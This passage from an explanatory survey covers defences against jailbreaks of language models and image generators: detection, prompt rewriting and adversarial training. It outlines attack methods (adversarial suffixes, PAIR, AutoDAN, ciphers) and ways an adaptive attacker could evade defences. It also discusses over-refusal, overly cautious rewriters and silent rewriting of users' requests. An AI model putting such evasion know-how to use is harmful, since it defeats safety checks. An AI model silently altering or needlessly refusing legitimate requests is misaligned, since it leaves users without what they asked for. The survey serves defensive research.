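SAID's developers acknowledge that they tested only static attacks. This is a serious gap, since the model that writes the summary is the same model the attacker is already trying to mislead. An adaptive attacker could look for a prompt that produces both a harmless summary and a harmful answer. Backtranslation makes this harder because its second model doesn't read the attacker's prompt.

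### Matching the prompt with the reply

In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed SENTINEL, which uses the prompt and the unfinished reply. They assume that a harmful reply will resemble the part of the prompt that states the real request, however that request is disguised. In the forgery example, a reply about security paper and signatures would resemble the question about prescriptions more than the description of the novel's hero.

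At intervals during the reply, SENTINEL divides the prompt and the unfinished reply into short overlapping passages. It represents each passage as a list of numbers taken from the target model's final layer, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It then gives every passage a weight by minimising

pᵀDₓᵧq − α(pᵀDₓₓp + qᵀDᵧᵧq)

Here p contains the weights of the prompt's passages and q those of the reply's, with each set adding up to one. The matrix Dₓᵧ holds the distances between prompt passages and reply passages, so the first term favours pairs with similar meanings. Dₓₓ and Dᵧᵧ hold the distances between passages within the prompt and within the reply. The part in brackets rewards variety, because otherwise all the weight could go to a single pair of passages. The constant α controls how much variety matters.

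SENTINEL then deletes the words with low weights, at several levels of strictness, and keeps a few extracts that differ from one another. It judges how harmful they are by measuring how closely the model's internal activity matches the pattern that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the average is too high, the model stops writing and refuses.

SENTINEL is closer to editing than to rewriting, and it needs no second model. However, the target model must process the extracts for each check. The defender also needs access to that model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model from another company usually couldn't use SENTINEL.

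On Vicuna-7B, SENTINEL cut the ASR from 82% to 6% for suffixes, from 67% to 7% for PAIR and from 85% to 3% for AutoDAN. The researchers set the harm threshold to let through about 97.5% of ordinary harmless prompts, and it roughly did. But on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, over-refusal rose from 5% to 21% on Vicuna-7B and from 7% to 30% on Llama 3. Competing defences with similar ASRs often refused even more, but this is still a serious drawback for users with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

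Unlike SAID, SENTINEL has been tested against a white-box adaptive attack. The attacker searched for suffixes that would give the words of the real request lower weights than irrelevant words. When a suffix did this, the replies tended to drift off topic or turn into gibberish. When the attacker also forced the reply to stay on topic, SENTINEL identified the real request again. The ASR stayed between 3% and 7% throughout.

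That is good evidence for the matching step, but the attacker did not try to lower the harm score directly. Someone with full access to the model could search for a suffix that leaves the request visible while making the model's internal activity look harmless.

### Comparing a request with its rewrites

*SRD-Guard* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) returns to rewriting the prompt, but also measures how much more dangerous the request looks in plainer words. If it looks much more dangerous, the original wording may have been hiding something. If it looks equally safe, the context was probably innocent.

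DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrites each prompt five times. It is instructed to state the user's real aim more directly, without adding new aims or softening harmful ones, and it may keep context that matters to the request. Four small language models (Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen 2.5) then score the original and every rewrite for risk from 0 to 10. This takes 24 scoring calls per prompt, in addition to the rewriting.

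SRD-Guard averages the four scores for each text. Call the original's average S₀ and the rewrites' averages S₁ to S₅. It then applies these rules in order:

1. If any of the six averages is 6 or more, it blocks the request.
2. If all six are below 3, it passes the original to the target model unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it calculates Δ = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅)/5 − S₀. If Δ is above zero, it sends the target model the rewrite with the highest score, along with a safety warning.
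4. If Δ is zero or below, it sends the original with a warning.

Suppose the forger's request scores 3.2 and its rewrites score 4.1, 4.8, 5.2, 3.9 and 4.5. No score reaches 6, so SRD-Guard doesn't block the request, but the scores aren't all below 3. The rewrites average 4.5, so Δ is 4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3. The target model therefore receives the rewrite that scored 5.2, with a warning.

The defence sends the riskiest version because the target model is most likely to recognise and refuse it. The target can still answer if it finds the request acceptable. However, an honest novelist might lose some useful context because the target would be answering the rewrite instead of the original prompt.

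Wang, Wan and Wang used 300 harmful requests, each disguised with three attacks: DeepInception, a cipher and UniAttack. They measured over-refusal on 300 difficult but harmless prompts from OR-Bench. On a version of Llama 3 with its safety training largely removed, SRD-Guard stopped 91.44% of attacks on average, and the over-refusal rate was 8%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it stopped all the attacks, and the over-refusal rate was 12%. Without any defence, the over-refusal rates were already about 6% and 10%, so SRD-Guard added only about two percentage points.

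Intention analysis did well against most of the same attacks, but it made Llama 3 refuse 46% of the harmless prompts and DeepSeek refuse 38%. As with SAID, the developers of a competing method ran this comparison.

The strongest evidence that rewriting exposes hidden requests is that the defence worked less well when the researchers removed the rewrites but kept the scorers. Average defence success fell from 91% to 51% on Llama 3 and from 100% to 65% on DeepSeek. Without the rewrites, over-refusal hardly changed on Llama 3 and rose slightly on DeepSeek. The rewrites therefore helped the system identify harmful requests, rather than simply making it refuse more often. Plain paraphrasing had not done this in earlier tests, perhaps because the paraphraser had not been instructed to look for the user's aim.

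But the exact results seem to depend heavily on the choice of scorers. In another test with the cipher on Llama 3, four scorers stopped 85% of attacks with 8% over-refusal. Adding a fifth, Phi-3-Mini, reduced defence success to 66% and raised over-refusal to 32%. The thresholds of 3 and 6 may suit these four models and need adjusting for others.

Over-refusal fell from 24% with one rewrite to 8% with five, then rose to 12% with seven. This is also hard to explain, because a single rewrite with a score of 6 is enough to block a request, so adding rewrites should lead to more refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers suggest that five gives a good balance between variety and stability. Five may also have happened to suit this set of prompts, in which case the rate would probably be higher than 8% on new ones.

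SRD-Guard has been tested only against static attacks. Its developers assumed that attackers know nothing about the defence, so they didn't test prompts written to mislead the rewriter or the scorers.

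## Can a harmful prompt be rewritten into a harmless one?

A harm-removing rewrite is meant for a model to carry out, unlike an intent-revealing rewrite. For example, someone who asks for a painting of a knight beside a bleeding dragon might receive one in which the dragon is sleeping.

Researchers have studied this approach mostly for image generators. In a typical system, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The generator then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using those numbers to steer towards a picture that fits the prompt.

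### From DALL·E to trained rewriters

Developers were already altering prompts in 2022, though their aim was to reduce bias. The Tech Policy Press article *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* cites evidence that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 added words such as "black" or "woman" to requests for a picture of a doctor, because it would otherwise draw mostly white men.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT reworded each request before DALL·E 3 received it, partly to add details that would make a better picture. ChatGPT also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. In addition, ChatGPT refused some requests, classifiers and word lists blocked others, and another classifier checked the finished pictures.

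OpenAI also tested a second rewrite to bring prompts closer to its guidelines, including those on describing people in more varied ways. A specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score for following the guidelines from 64.0 to 77.1. OpenAI still launched DALL·E 3 without the second rewrite, citing delay and complexity.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024, *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*) trained a language model to rewrite prompts. It first learned from pairs of toxic prompts and clean versions. Further training rewarded rewrites that produced safe pictures and still matched the prompt. In a later comparison by Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025, *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*), this model cut the share of unsafe pictures from 49% to 24%.

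That comparison used prompts from I2P, a collection of about 4,700 prompts that people wrote for image generators and that often lead to inappropriate pictures. Most later studies also use I2P, usually with a version of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely available generators. But they select different prompts and judge the pictures differently, so a lower figure in one study doesn't necessarily mean a better defence.

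### Asking GPT-4o to make prompts safe

A general-purpose model can also rewrite prompts without special training. Peng, Tang and colleagues tested this as a baseline for their own method in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024). They gave GPT-4o a list of unsuitable themes, such as violence, nudity and suffering, and told it to make each prompt safe while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. One of the two examples in the instructions changed "crying spaghetti" to "dancing spaghetti". Few people would find crying spaghetti harmful, so this example probably encouraged GPT-4o to make unnecessary changes.

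The researchers used the 331 hardest prompts in I2P, those labelled as producing inappropriate pictures more than 90% of the time. For each baseline, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made ten pictures per prompt, and the researchers kept the safest. They judged it with Q16, an image safety classifier, and with four models that take both pictures and text as input, counting a picture as unsafe if at least two of the four flagged it. The CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the user's original prompt, and higher is better.

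| Defence | Unsafe according to Q16 | Unsafe according to the four models | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 5% | 9% | 18.3 |
| Negative prompt | 17% | 9% | 25.6 |
| Prompt-noise optimisation | 1% | 5% | 23.9 |

GPT-4o's rewrites removed most of the unsafe content, but the CLIP score fell by a third. Some loss is unavoidable, because a safe picture can't fully match an unsafe prompt. However, the negative prompt, a list of things for the generator to avoid, lowered the score much less. It covered the same themes as GPT-4o's instructions and removed unsafe content equally well according to the four models, though not according to Q16. GPT-4o therefore seems to have changed the prompts more than necessary.

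Peng and colleagues' own method repeatedly adjusts the encoded prompt and the noise until Q16 rates the picture as safe. That gives it an unfair advantage in the Q16 column, but it also did best in the four models' evaluations.

Choosing the safest of ten pictures makes the baselines look better than they would in ordinary use. When the undefended generator made only one picture per prompt, Q16 classified 73% as unsafe instead of 43%. Q16 recognises nudity poorly. In the researchers' own test on explicit and ordinary pictures, it classified only 45% correctly.

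Peng and colleagues also tested several defences on prompts designed to get past safety measures, but they left GPT-4o out of that comparison. Their results show how well GPT-4o cleans up openly problematic prompts, but not how well it resists an attacker.

### Rewriting only the risky prompts

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, put a detector in front of the rewriter, as Jain and colleagues had suggested for paraphrasing. Their system, VALOR, looks for forbidden words and also compares the prompt with known unsafe phrases. It flags the prompt if

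max cos(f(p), f(r)) > τ

Here f turns a text into a list of numbers, p is the prompt, and r is any of the unsafe phrases. The function cos measures how similar the two lists are, and the threshold τ sets how similar they must be. This can catch a harmful prompt that avoids every forbidden word.

Another check looks for elements that are inappropriate only in combination, such as pole dancing and a session of Congress. VALOR also analyses the grammar of prompts that forbid something. An image generator may respond to "naked running is forbidden" by drawing a naked runner, because it has no good way to depict a prohibition. Rewriting the prompt to ask for a warning sign would be safer and closer to what the user meant.

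VALOR uses a language model to rewrite flagged prompts, with different instructions for each type of risk. If the resulting image still fails a safety check, VALOR regenerates it in a safer style, such as illustration.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 32.1% to 7.3% on the sexual prompts in I2P, and from 16.8% to 0.4% on 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan. The CLIP score rose slightly, from 26.7 to 27.7 on the I2P prompts and from 19.8 to 20.5 on the 4chan prompts. This is surprising, since GPT-4o's rewrites had lowered it so much. The researchers may have compared the pictures with the rewritten prompts, in which case the scores don't measure whether users got what they originally wanted.

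The detector's value is clearer in a test on 412 prompts about behaviour in culturally sensitive places, roughly 40% of them harmless. VALOR wrongly flagged 6.5% of the harmless prompts and missed 11.2% of the unsafe ones. Without the detector, the system rewrote every prompt, so it missed no unsafe ones but changed all the harmless ones.

The choice of rewriter also matters. In a test with ambiguous prompts, VALOR missed about a third of the unsafe ones when it used Qwen1.5-1.8B, the smallest of four language models, but it mostly missed fewer than 10% with the other three. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a safety mechanism should be about as capable as the model it protects. Rewriting added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

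On prompts from four published attacks, VALOR also removed at least 98% of the harmful content. But these attacks were static, and an attacker who knew about the word list and the similarity check could look for a prompt that avoids both.

### Looking at the picture

Jeon and colleagues let the rewriter see the generated picture. The generator first makes a picture from the user's original prompt. The rewriter, a model that can read text and pictures, then either accepts the picture or rewrites the prompt for the generator to try again. This continues until the rewriter accepts a picture or reaches a fixed number of rewrites.

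To train the rewriter, the researchers made pictures from 3,390 I2P prompts and asked GPT-4.1 whether to keep or rewrite each prompt. The rewriter learned to imitate these decisions. In a second stage of training, it received a score for each picture:

R = S + β × A

S is a safety score from Q16, A is the CLIP measure of how well the picture matches the original prompt, and β sets the importance of A. The training rewarded any increase in R from the old picture to the new one. It also gave the rewriter a bonus of 0.3 for keeping a picture, so a rewrite was worthwhile only if it was likely to raise R by more than 0.3.

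The researchers tested two sizes of rewriter on 300 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a picture as unsafe if either Q16 or the nudity detector NudeNet flagged it. The BLIP score is another measure of how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Rewriter | Unsafe pictures | BLIP score | Rewriter accepted a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues' text-only model | 24% | 0.230 | – |
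| Small model, one rewrite | 18% | 0.233 | 8% |
| Small model, up to three rewrites | 13% | 0.212 | 15% |
| Larger model, one rewrite | 19% | 0.245 | 37% |
| Larger model, up to three rewrites | 16% | 0.239 | 89% |

With one rewrite, the small model produced fewer unsafe pictures than the text-only model and matched the prompt about equally well. More rewrites made the pictures safer but less faithful to the prompt. Since the rewriter was trained on Q16's scores, judging the pictures with Q16 may exaggerate the improvement.

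The last column shows that the small model was far too cautious. According to the classifiers, about half of the pictures made without the defense were already safe, but the model accepted only 8% without a rewrite. One reason may be that the researchers told GPT-4.1 to be "extremely conservative" when it made the training decisions. The larger model accepted 37% and kept closer to the users' prompts, with only slightly more unsafe pictures.

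Rewriting also worked well alongside a negative prompt. The negative prompt alone reduced the unsafe share to 27%, and adding one rewrite by the small model reduced it to 10%.

### Changing the encoded prompt

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, changed the numbers that the generator receives instead of the user's words. Their method, PromptSan, starts with a classifier that estimates the probability c that a prompt is harmful. If c is too high, one version of PromptSan calculates the loss

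L = −log(1 − c)

which grows as the prompt looks more harmful. It finds the tokens with the strongest influence on L and gradually adjusts their numbers until L is low enough. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

The other version adds a learned 20-token suffix to any prompt that the classifier flags. The researchers optimised the suffix to make the generator's output safe, the reverse of what an adversarial suffix does. They trained it against both a text classifier and an image classifier, since a prompt that looks safe may still produce an unsafe picture.

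On I2P, NudeNet's detections fell from 659 without a defence to 43 with the edit and 38 with the suffix, a reduction of about 94%. NudeNet counts body parts, including feet and armpits, so one picture can contribute several detections, and the totals don't reveal what share of the pictures was unsafe.

Editing only the most influential tenth of the tokens worked best. When the researchers allowed edits to half of the tokens, the count rose from 43 to 92. They suggest that a few words cause most of the harm in a typical prompt, which would also explain how a rewrite can sometimes make a picture safe without changing much else.

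Combining the two versions did not help. Editing the prompt and then adding the suffix left 47 detections, while adding the suffix first left 201. The suffix may have made the prompt look safe to the classifier, so the later edit no longer changed the right tokens.

The researchers measured fidelity on 30,000 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. PromptSan's CLIP score was 30.7, compared with 29.4 to 31.3 for five competing defences. Its FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones (lower is better), was 15.2, compared with 13.4 to 20.9 for the others. These results suggest that PromptSan does little damage to ordinary requests, but they don't show how much of a harmful prompt's innocent content it preserves.

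PromptSan also needs access to the encoded prompt, which a company that rents an image generator usually can't change. The company can still ask GPT-4o to rewrite the text of the prompt.

### Safe words, unsafe pictures

All text rewriting is limited because harmless words can produce unsafe pictures, and a rewriter that reads only the prompt is unlikely to change those words. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3, people could ask for "red liquid" instead of blood. Users who weren't seeking unsafe pictures sometimes received suggestive ones, including from a prompt about a picnic. Peng and colleagues note that the word "Japanese" can lead Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce sexual images because of associations in its training data.

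One remedy is to check the picture as well, as OpenAI, Zhao and colleagues, and Jeon and colleagues all did. This helps, but 13% of the pictures were still unsafe after Jeon and colleagues' small model had rewritten the prompts up to three times. The generator also has to finish each picture before the rewriter can check it.

*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) describes a method that avoids some of this delay. It estimates the finished picture while the generator is still removing noise. If the estimate resembles a prohibited concept too closely, the method adjusts the encoded prompt and restarts from the same noise. Pictures that never trigger the check take almost no extra time. The researchers included prompt rewriting by GPT-4o-mini among their baselines, and argue that text-only defences can miss what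 is forming in the picture.

### Changes the user did not ask for

Users may not realize that the system objected to their request if it rewrites the prompt instead of refusing. The Decoder, a technology news site, called DALL·E 3's rewriting "a stealth moderation system". Tech Policy Press likewise objected that users may not know about the changes. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning and introduce biases. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

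Developers can answer part of this objection by showing users the new prompt. Microsoft's version of DALL·E 3 returns the rewritten prompt with the picture to the app that made the request, so users see the new prompt only if the app displays it. They also can't decline the rewrite, which is automatic.

Another option is to refuse openly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that refuse prohibited requests before they reach the image generator. OpenAI also uses a separate model to check the generator's inputs and outputs. An open refusal is clearer than a silent rewrite, but a user with a mostly innocent request may get nothing.

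Innocent prompts are harder to protect, because a system has to recognise them first. VALOR's detector avoided flagging most of them, but the trade-off was that it missed some unsafe prompts. VALOR's CLIP score on harmless COCO captions was the same as the undefended generator's. But these captions describe everyday scenes, so the score is little evidence of how well VALOR serves users who want a horror illustration or a medical drawing.

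### Why pictures suit this method better than questions

A picture usually has many parts, and losing one can leave most of the others intact. The user who wanted a knight and a bleeding dragon still gets a knight and a dragon, and can easily see what has changed. A prompt also rarely has a single correct picture, so a somewhat different one may be good enough.

A harmful request for information often has no harmless part to preserve. If someone asks how to forge a medical prescription, the paraphraser has to choose a new subject, such as why prescriptions have security features, and the target model answers that question instead. A pharmacist who wants to recognise forged prescriptions might get the same general answer without learning that the system had replaced her question. Training the target model to give a safe partial answer avoids this problem because the model still sees the original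 question.

The difference isn't absolute, because a rewriter could tone down a violent scene in a short story much as it would in a painting, and some pictures have to be accurate. Zhao and colleagues' test prompts, for example, include Holocaust remembrance and warnings about drug abuse. Removing all signs of suffering from such pictures could make them misleading.

The usual measures would also overstate how well harm-removing rewrites work on questions. An answer about security features doesn't help the forger, so it counts as a success for the defence under the ASR. A test of over-refusal that counts only refusals would miss the pharmacist's problem, because she received an answer.

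## How does adversarial training teach a model to resist attacks?

Adversarial training adjusts the model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests even when they include a jailbreak attack. Paraphrasing the prompt leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

Jain and colleagues tried a simple version of this in 2023, alongside their experiments with paraphrasing. They trained LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, to follow instructions. For about a fifth of the training, they replaced the usual instructions with harmful prompts that people had written to test Anthropic's models, and trained LLaMA to answer these with an apology. In another run, they added the harmful prompts only after the ordinary instruction training.

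| Training | ASR, plain harmful requests | ASR with suffix | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Harmful prompts added afterwards | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

Training on harmful prompts barely helped, but this is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. The data contained no adversarial suffixes, and even the best of these models still answered 89% of plain harmful requests, so it had hardly learned to refuse.

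The researchers also tried a stronger variant that both taught the model to apologise and made the harmful replies in the collection less likely. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, it repeated a single token in response to almost every prompt. They didn't measure its ASR because the model was unusable.

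Jain and colleagues left adversarial suffixes out of training because finding them took too long. An attacker can alter an image to fool a classifier in fewer than ten small adjustments, so developers can easily produce new attacks at every step of training. Finding a single suffix requires thousands of evaluations of the language model and could take hours on several processors. The search is slow because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts.

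### The training objective

Adversarial training alternates between attack and defence. An inner step searches for the change to a harmful prompt that most weakens the model's refusal. An outer step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses the changed prompt.

Let x be a harmful prompt, h a harmful reply to it and r a refusal. The inner step finds the change δ* that maximises

log p(h | x + δ)

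over all the changes δ that the developer allows. Here p is the probability that the model gives to a reply after reading the changed prompt. The outer step adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −log p(r | x + δ*) + log p(h | x + δ*) − log p(a | u)

where u is a harmless prompt and a is a good answer to it. In practice, developers average each term over many prompts. Minimising L makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, while the last term protects the model's utility by keeping good answers likely.

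Without that last term, a model can achieve a very low loss by refusing everything. Jain and colleagues found that a model trained only on harmful prompts soon refused harmless ones too.

Including harmless data doesn't always prevent a collapse, as their unusable variant showed. One likely reason is that log p(h | x + δ*) has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of the harmful reply from 1% to 0.01% lowers L by as much as reducing it from 100% to 1%. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of a reply that the model would almost never give, and damage the model's other abilities by doing so.

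### Reusing attacked prompts

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) was the first method to get good results against several attacks. It appeared in *HarmBench* (2024), which compared 18 attacks on 33 models. The results are now out of date, but R2D2 introduced a useful way to save computation.

Finding one suffix for a model with seven billion weights took 20 minutes on an A100, a powerful AI processor. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of attacked prompts and improves them little by little:

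1. The pool starts with 180 harmful prompts, each with a suffix.
2. At each training step, the program picks eight of them at random and runs five steps of the suffix search against the current model.
3. It adjusts the model's weights using these eight prompts and some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool so that the suffixes remain varied.

The 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Finding eight new suffixes from scratch at each step would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

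R2D2 also replaces log p(h | x + δ*) with −log(1 − p(h | x + δ*)). The new term approaches zero as the harmful reply becomes unlikely, so lowering the reply's probability further barely reduces the loss.

After Mistral 7B was trained with R2D2, suffix attacks against it succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, which had both gone through ordinary safety training. The R2D2 model seemed only slightly less useful than the standard instruction-trained version of Mistral, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench compared with 6.5.

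But R2D2 had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that earlier tests used the model's chat template for harmful requests but not when measuring utility. The template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and a real chatbot uses it for every message. With the template, R2D2 often refused harmless prompts.

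To test this, they wrote 40 harmless prompts, such as a request for a story, in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones. They concluded that R2D2 had partly learned to refuse the grammar of its training prompts. This is a plausible result of training on a narrow set of commands that all had the same refusal as the correct answer.

### Changing numbers instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues found a much cheaper way to produce attacks. Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), changes these numbers and leaves the words alone. Because the numbers can vary smoothly, the program can calculate which direction makes the harmful reply more likely:

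δ_new = δ_old + s × sign(∇ log p(h | x + δ_old))

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each number in the embeddings. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and s sets the size of the step. CAT repeats this step ten times for each prompt. The total change to each token can't exceed a radius ε, which the researchers set between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.

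Producing one attacked example took about 128 times less computation than with R2D2, and the whole training took 299 times less.

CAT trains on changed embeddings that don't correspond to real tokens, so no user could type them. The changes are presumably also too small to turn one word into another. CAT is therefore useful only if a model that resists these changes also resists attacks written in text.

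Experiments in 2024 suggested that CAT made five models with between two and seven billion weights much more resistant to suffix attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR. The models reportedly stayed useful and refused far fewer harmless prompts than R2D2, but each attack was tested on only 40 harmful requests.

They kept the original log p(h | x + δ*) term but added cut-offs to stop training from pushing it too far. When they tried R2D2's replacement for that term, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

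They also developed CAPO, which needs no harmless training data. It compares the model with a copy of itself from before the training. If p₀ gives the copy's probabilities, CAPO calculates

d = log [p(r | x + δ*) / p₀(r | x)] − log [p(h | x + δ*) / p₀(h | x)]

CAPO minimises (d − 1/(2β))², where d measures how far training has shifted the model towards refusal and β is a constant. This term is smallest when the shift equals 1/(2β), so training doesn't reward the model for moving further from the original and refusing everything.

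Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes its changes deeper inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, the numbers that the model's layers pass to one another. The second, g, turns the activations into a reply. LAT adds a small change δ to the activations and trains the model to refuse when g receives f(x) + δ.

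The reasoning is that activations represent ideas more abstractly than embeddings do. A disguise may change every word of a request but barely change the model's internal representation of it, so training on activations might protect against many disguises at once. Circuit breakers, a related method, also train on activations but teach the model to disrupt harmful ones.

### Why would artificial changes protect against real text?

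Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered a mathematical explanation. They studied a simplified language model that receives N numerical examples and has to predict the next value. An attacker can alter M of the examples, each by at most ρ. After training on changed embeddings with radius ε, the model's expected error under this attack is at most

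O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix that produces the embeddings, and σ_min is the smallest. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The O( ) notation leaves out constant factors. Increasing ε makes the fraction smaller, so larger changes to the embeddings during training can lower the limit on the damage that altered examples can do, even though the training never altered the examples.

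This makes it more plausible that CAT can protect against real text but doesn't prove it. The simplified model solves linear equations and cannot refuse requests. The formula also gives only an upper limit, which can fall while the actual error stays the same. Training changes the singular values too, so increasing ε could affect the rest of the fraction.

The formula suggests that a model should resist attacks better if its singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT's loss:

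β × Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. They called the result ER-CAT and compared it with ordinary CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The ASRs below are averages over the attacks. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that each model won, after allowing for the length of the replies.

| Model | ASR: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
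|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 8% | 11% | 77% | 37% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 5% | 6% | 91% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 12% | 6% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 2% | 3% | 86% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 13% | 9% | 91% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemma 2B | 22% | 6% | 6% | 64% | 42% | 40% |

Both methods cut the ASR sharply, but they also made every model less useful, by much more than the 2024 results had suggested. Mistral's win rate under CAT fell from 91% to 16%, so its ASR may have fallen partly because the model no longer answers most prompts well.

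The evidence for ER-CAT's advantage is mixed. It preserved far more of Vicuna's usefulness and halved the ASR on Llama 2, but on Llama 3.1 it was slightly less safe and considerably less useful than CAT.

Besides adding the new penalty, Fu and Wang lowered the weight of the safety terms in the loss from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT. The lower weight would probably preserve more usefulness even without the penalty, which may explain the result for Vicuna. It doesn't explain why Llama 2 became safer. Neither safety nor usefulness showed a steady trend when the researchers varied β between 0.2 and 1, so it's hard to attribute the differences to the singular values.

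Training is now fast enough for many research groups to try such variations. CAT took 13 to 17 minutes on the five larger models, and ER-CAT took one to three minutes longer. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) notes that the amount of computation is still a concern when the training searches for attacks in real text.

### Training on personality instead of harm

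LAT saves computation but still needs a lot of data. The standard version uses 4,947 harmful prompts, plus 165,297 harmless ones to keep the model useful. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) replaced both sets with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires.

Latent personality alignment (LPA) trains a model to disagree with statements that describe someone as careless, unkind or emotionally unstable, such as "I insult people". None of the statements mentions a harmful request or a jailbreak. As in LAT, an inner step changes the model's activations to make it agree, and an outer step adjusts the weights so that it disagrees anyway. The procedure takes a few minutes on one processor.

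On Qwen3-8B, LPA brought the ASR close to zero for plain harmful requests and for five attacks: suffixes, AutoDAN, PAIR and two similar methods, AutoPrompt and TAP. Scores on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness barely changed. LPA took 30 training steps to do this, while LAT still had an ASR of about 5% on plain requests after 100.

A model trained to reject statements might just have become more likely to refuse in general. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that look harmful but aren't. Qwen3-8B originally refused 53% of them, compared with 66% after LPA and 99% after LAT.

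LPA therefore did much better than LAT, but it still made over-refusal noticeably worse. The LAT result also shows that general tests of utility can miss over-refusal. The researchers stopped LAT training before the model's scores on the three general tests, which contain no sensitive questions, began to fall, but by then the model was already refusing almost every borderline request.

The researchers suggest that good character traits and harm avoidance share some internal structure, so strengthening one strengthens the other. However, all their control experiments also eventually produced a low attack success rate, which complicates this explanation. In these controls, they reversed the answers so that the model had to claim bad traits and deny good ones, shuffled the answers at random, or used statements about unrelated traits such as interest in art.

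When the versions were compared at an ASR of about 5%, the original did at least 19% better on a short general knowledge test than any of the others, so the choice of statements matters for keeping the model useful. But almost any training that disturbs the activations seems able to lower the ASR, perhaps because a damaged model gives fewer coherent answers to harmful requests. A low ASR alone is therefore not evidence that the model has acquired a better character.

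The effect might also have come from a sentence in the training instructions that told the model it could refuse to answer and gave the wording of a refusal. When the researchers removed that sentence and retrained the model, the attack success rate (ASR) for plain requests was 4%, so the sentence did not cause most of the effect.

### Do larger models benefit more?

If larger models learned to resist attacks on their own, adversarial training would matter less as models grew. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2024) tested this with models from about 8 million to 14 billion weights. Most of the experiments used classifiers, which sort texts into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeds if adding a suffix to the text makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Such attacks are easy to score, but classifying a text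 is a simpler task than deciding whether and how to answer a request.

Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. When the models classified film reviews, suffixes fooled the smallest almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. HarmBench found no link between size and resistance within families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Resistance differed much more between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

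Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

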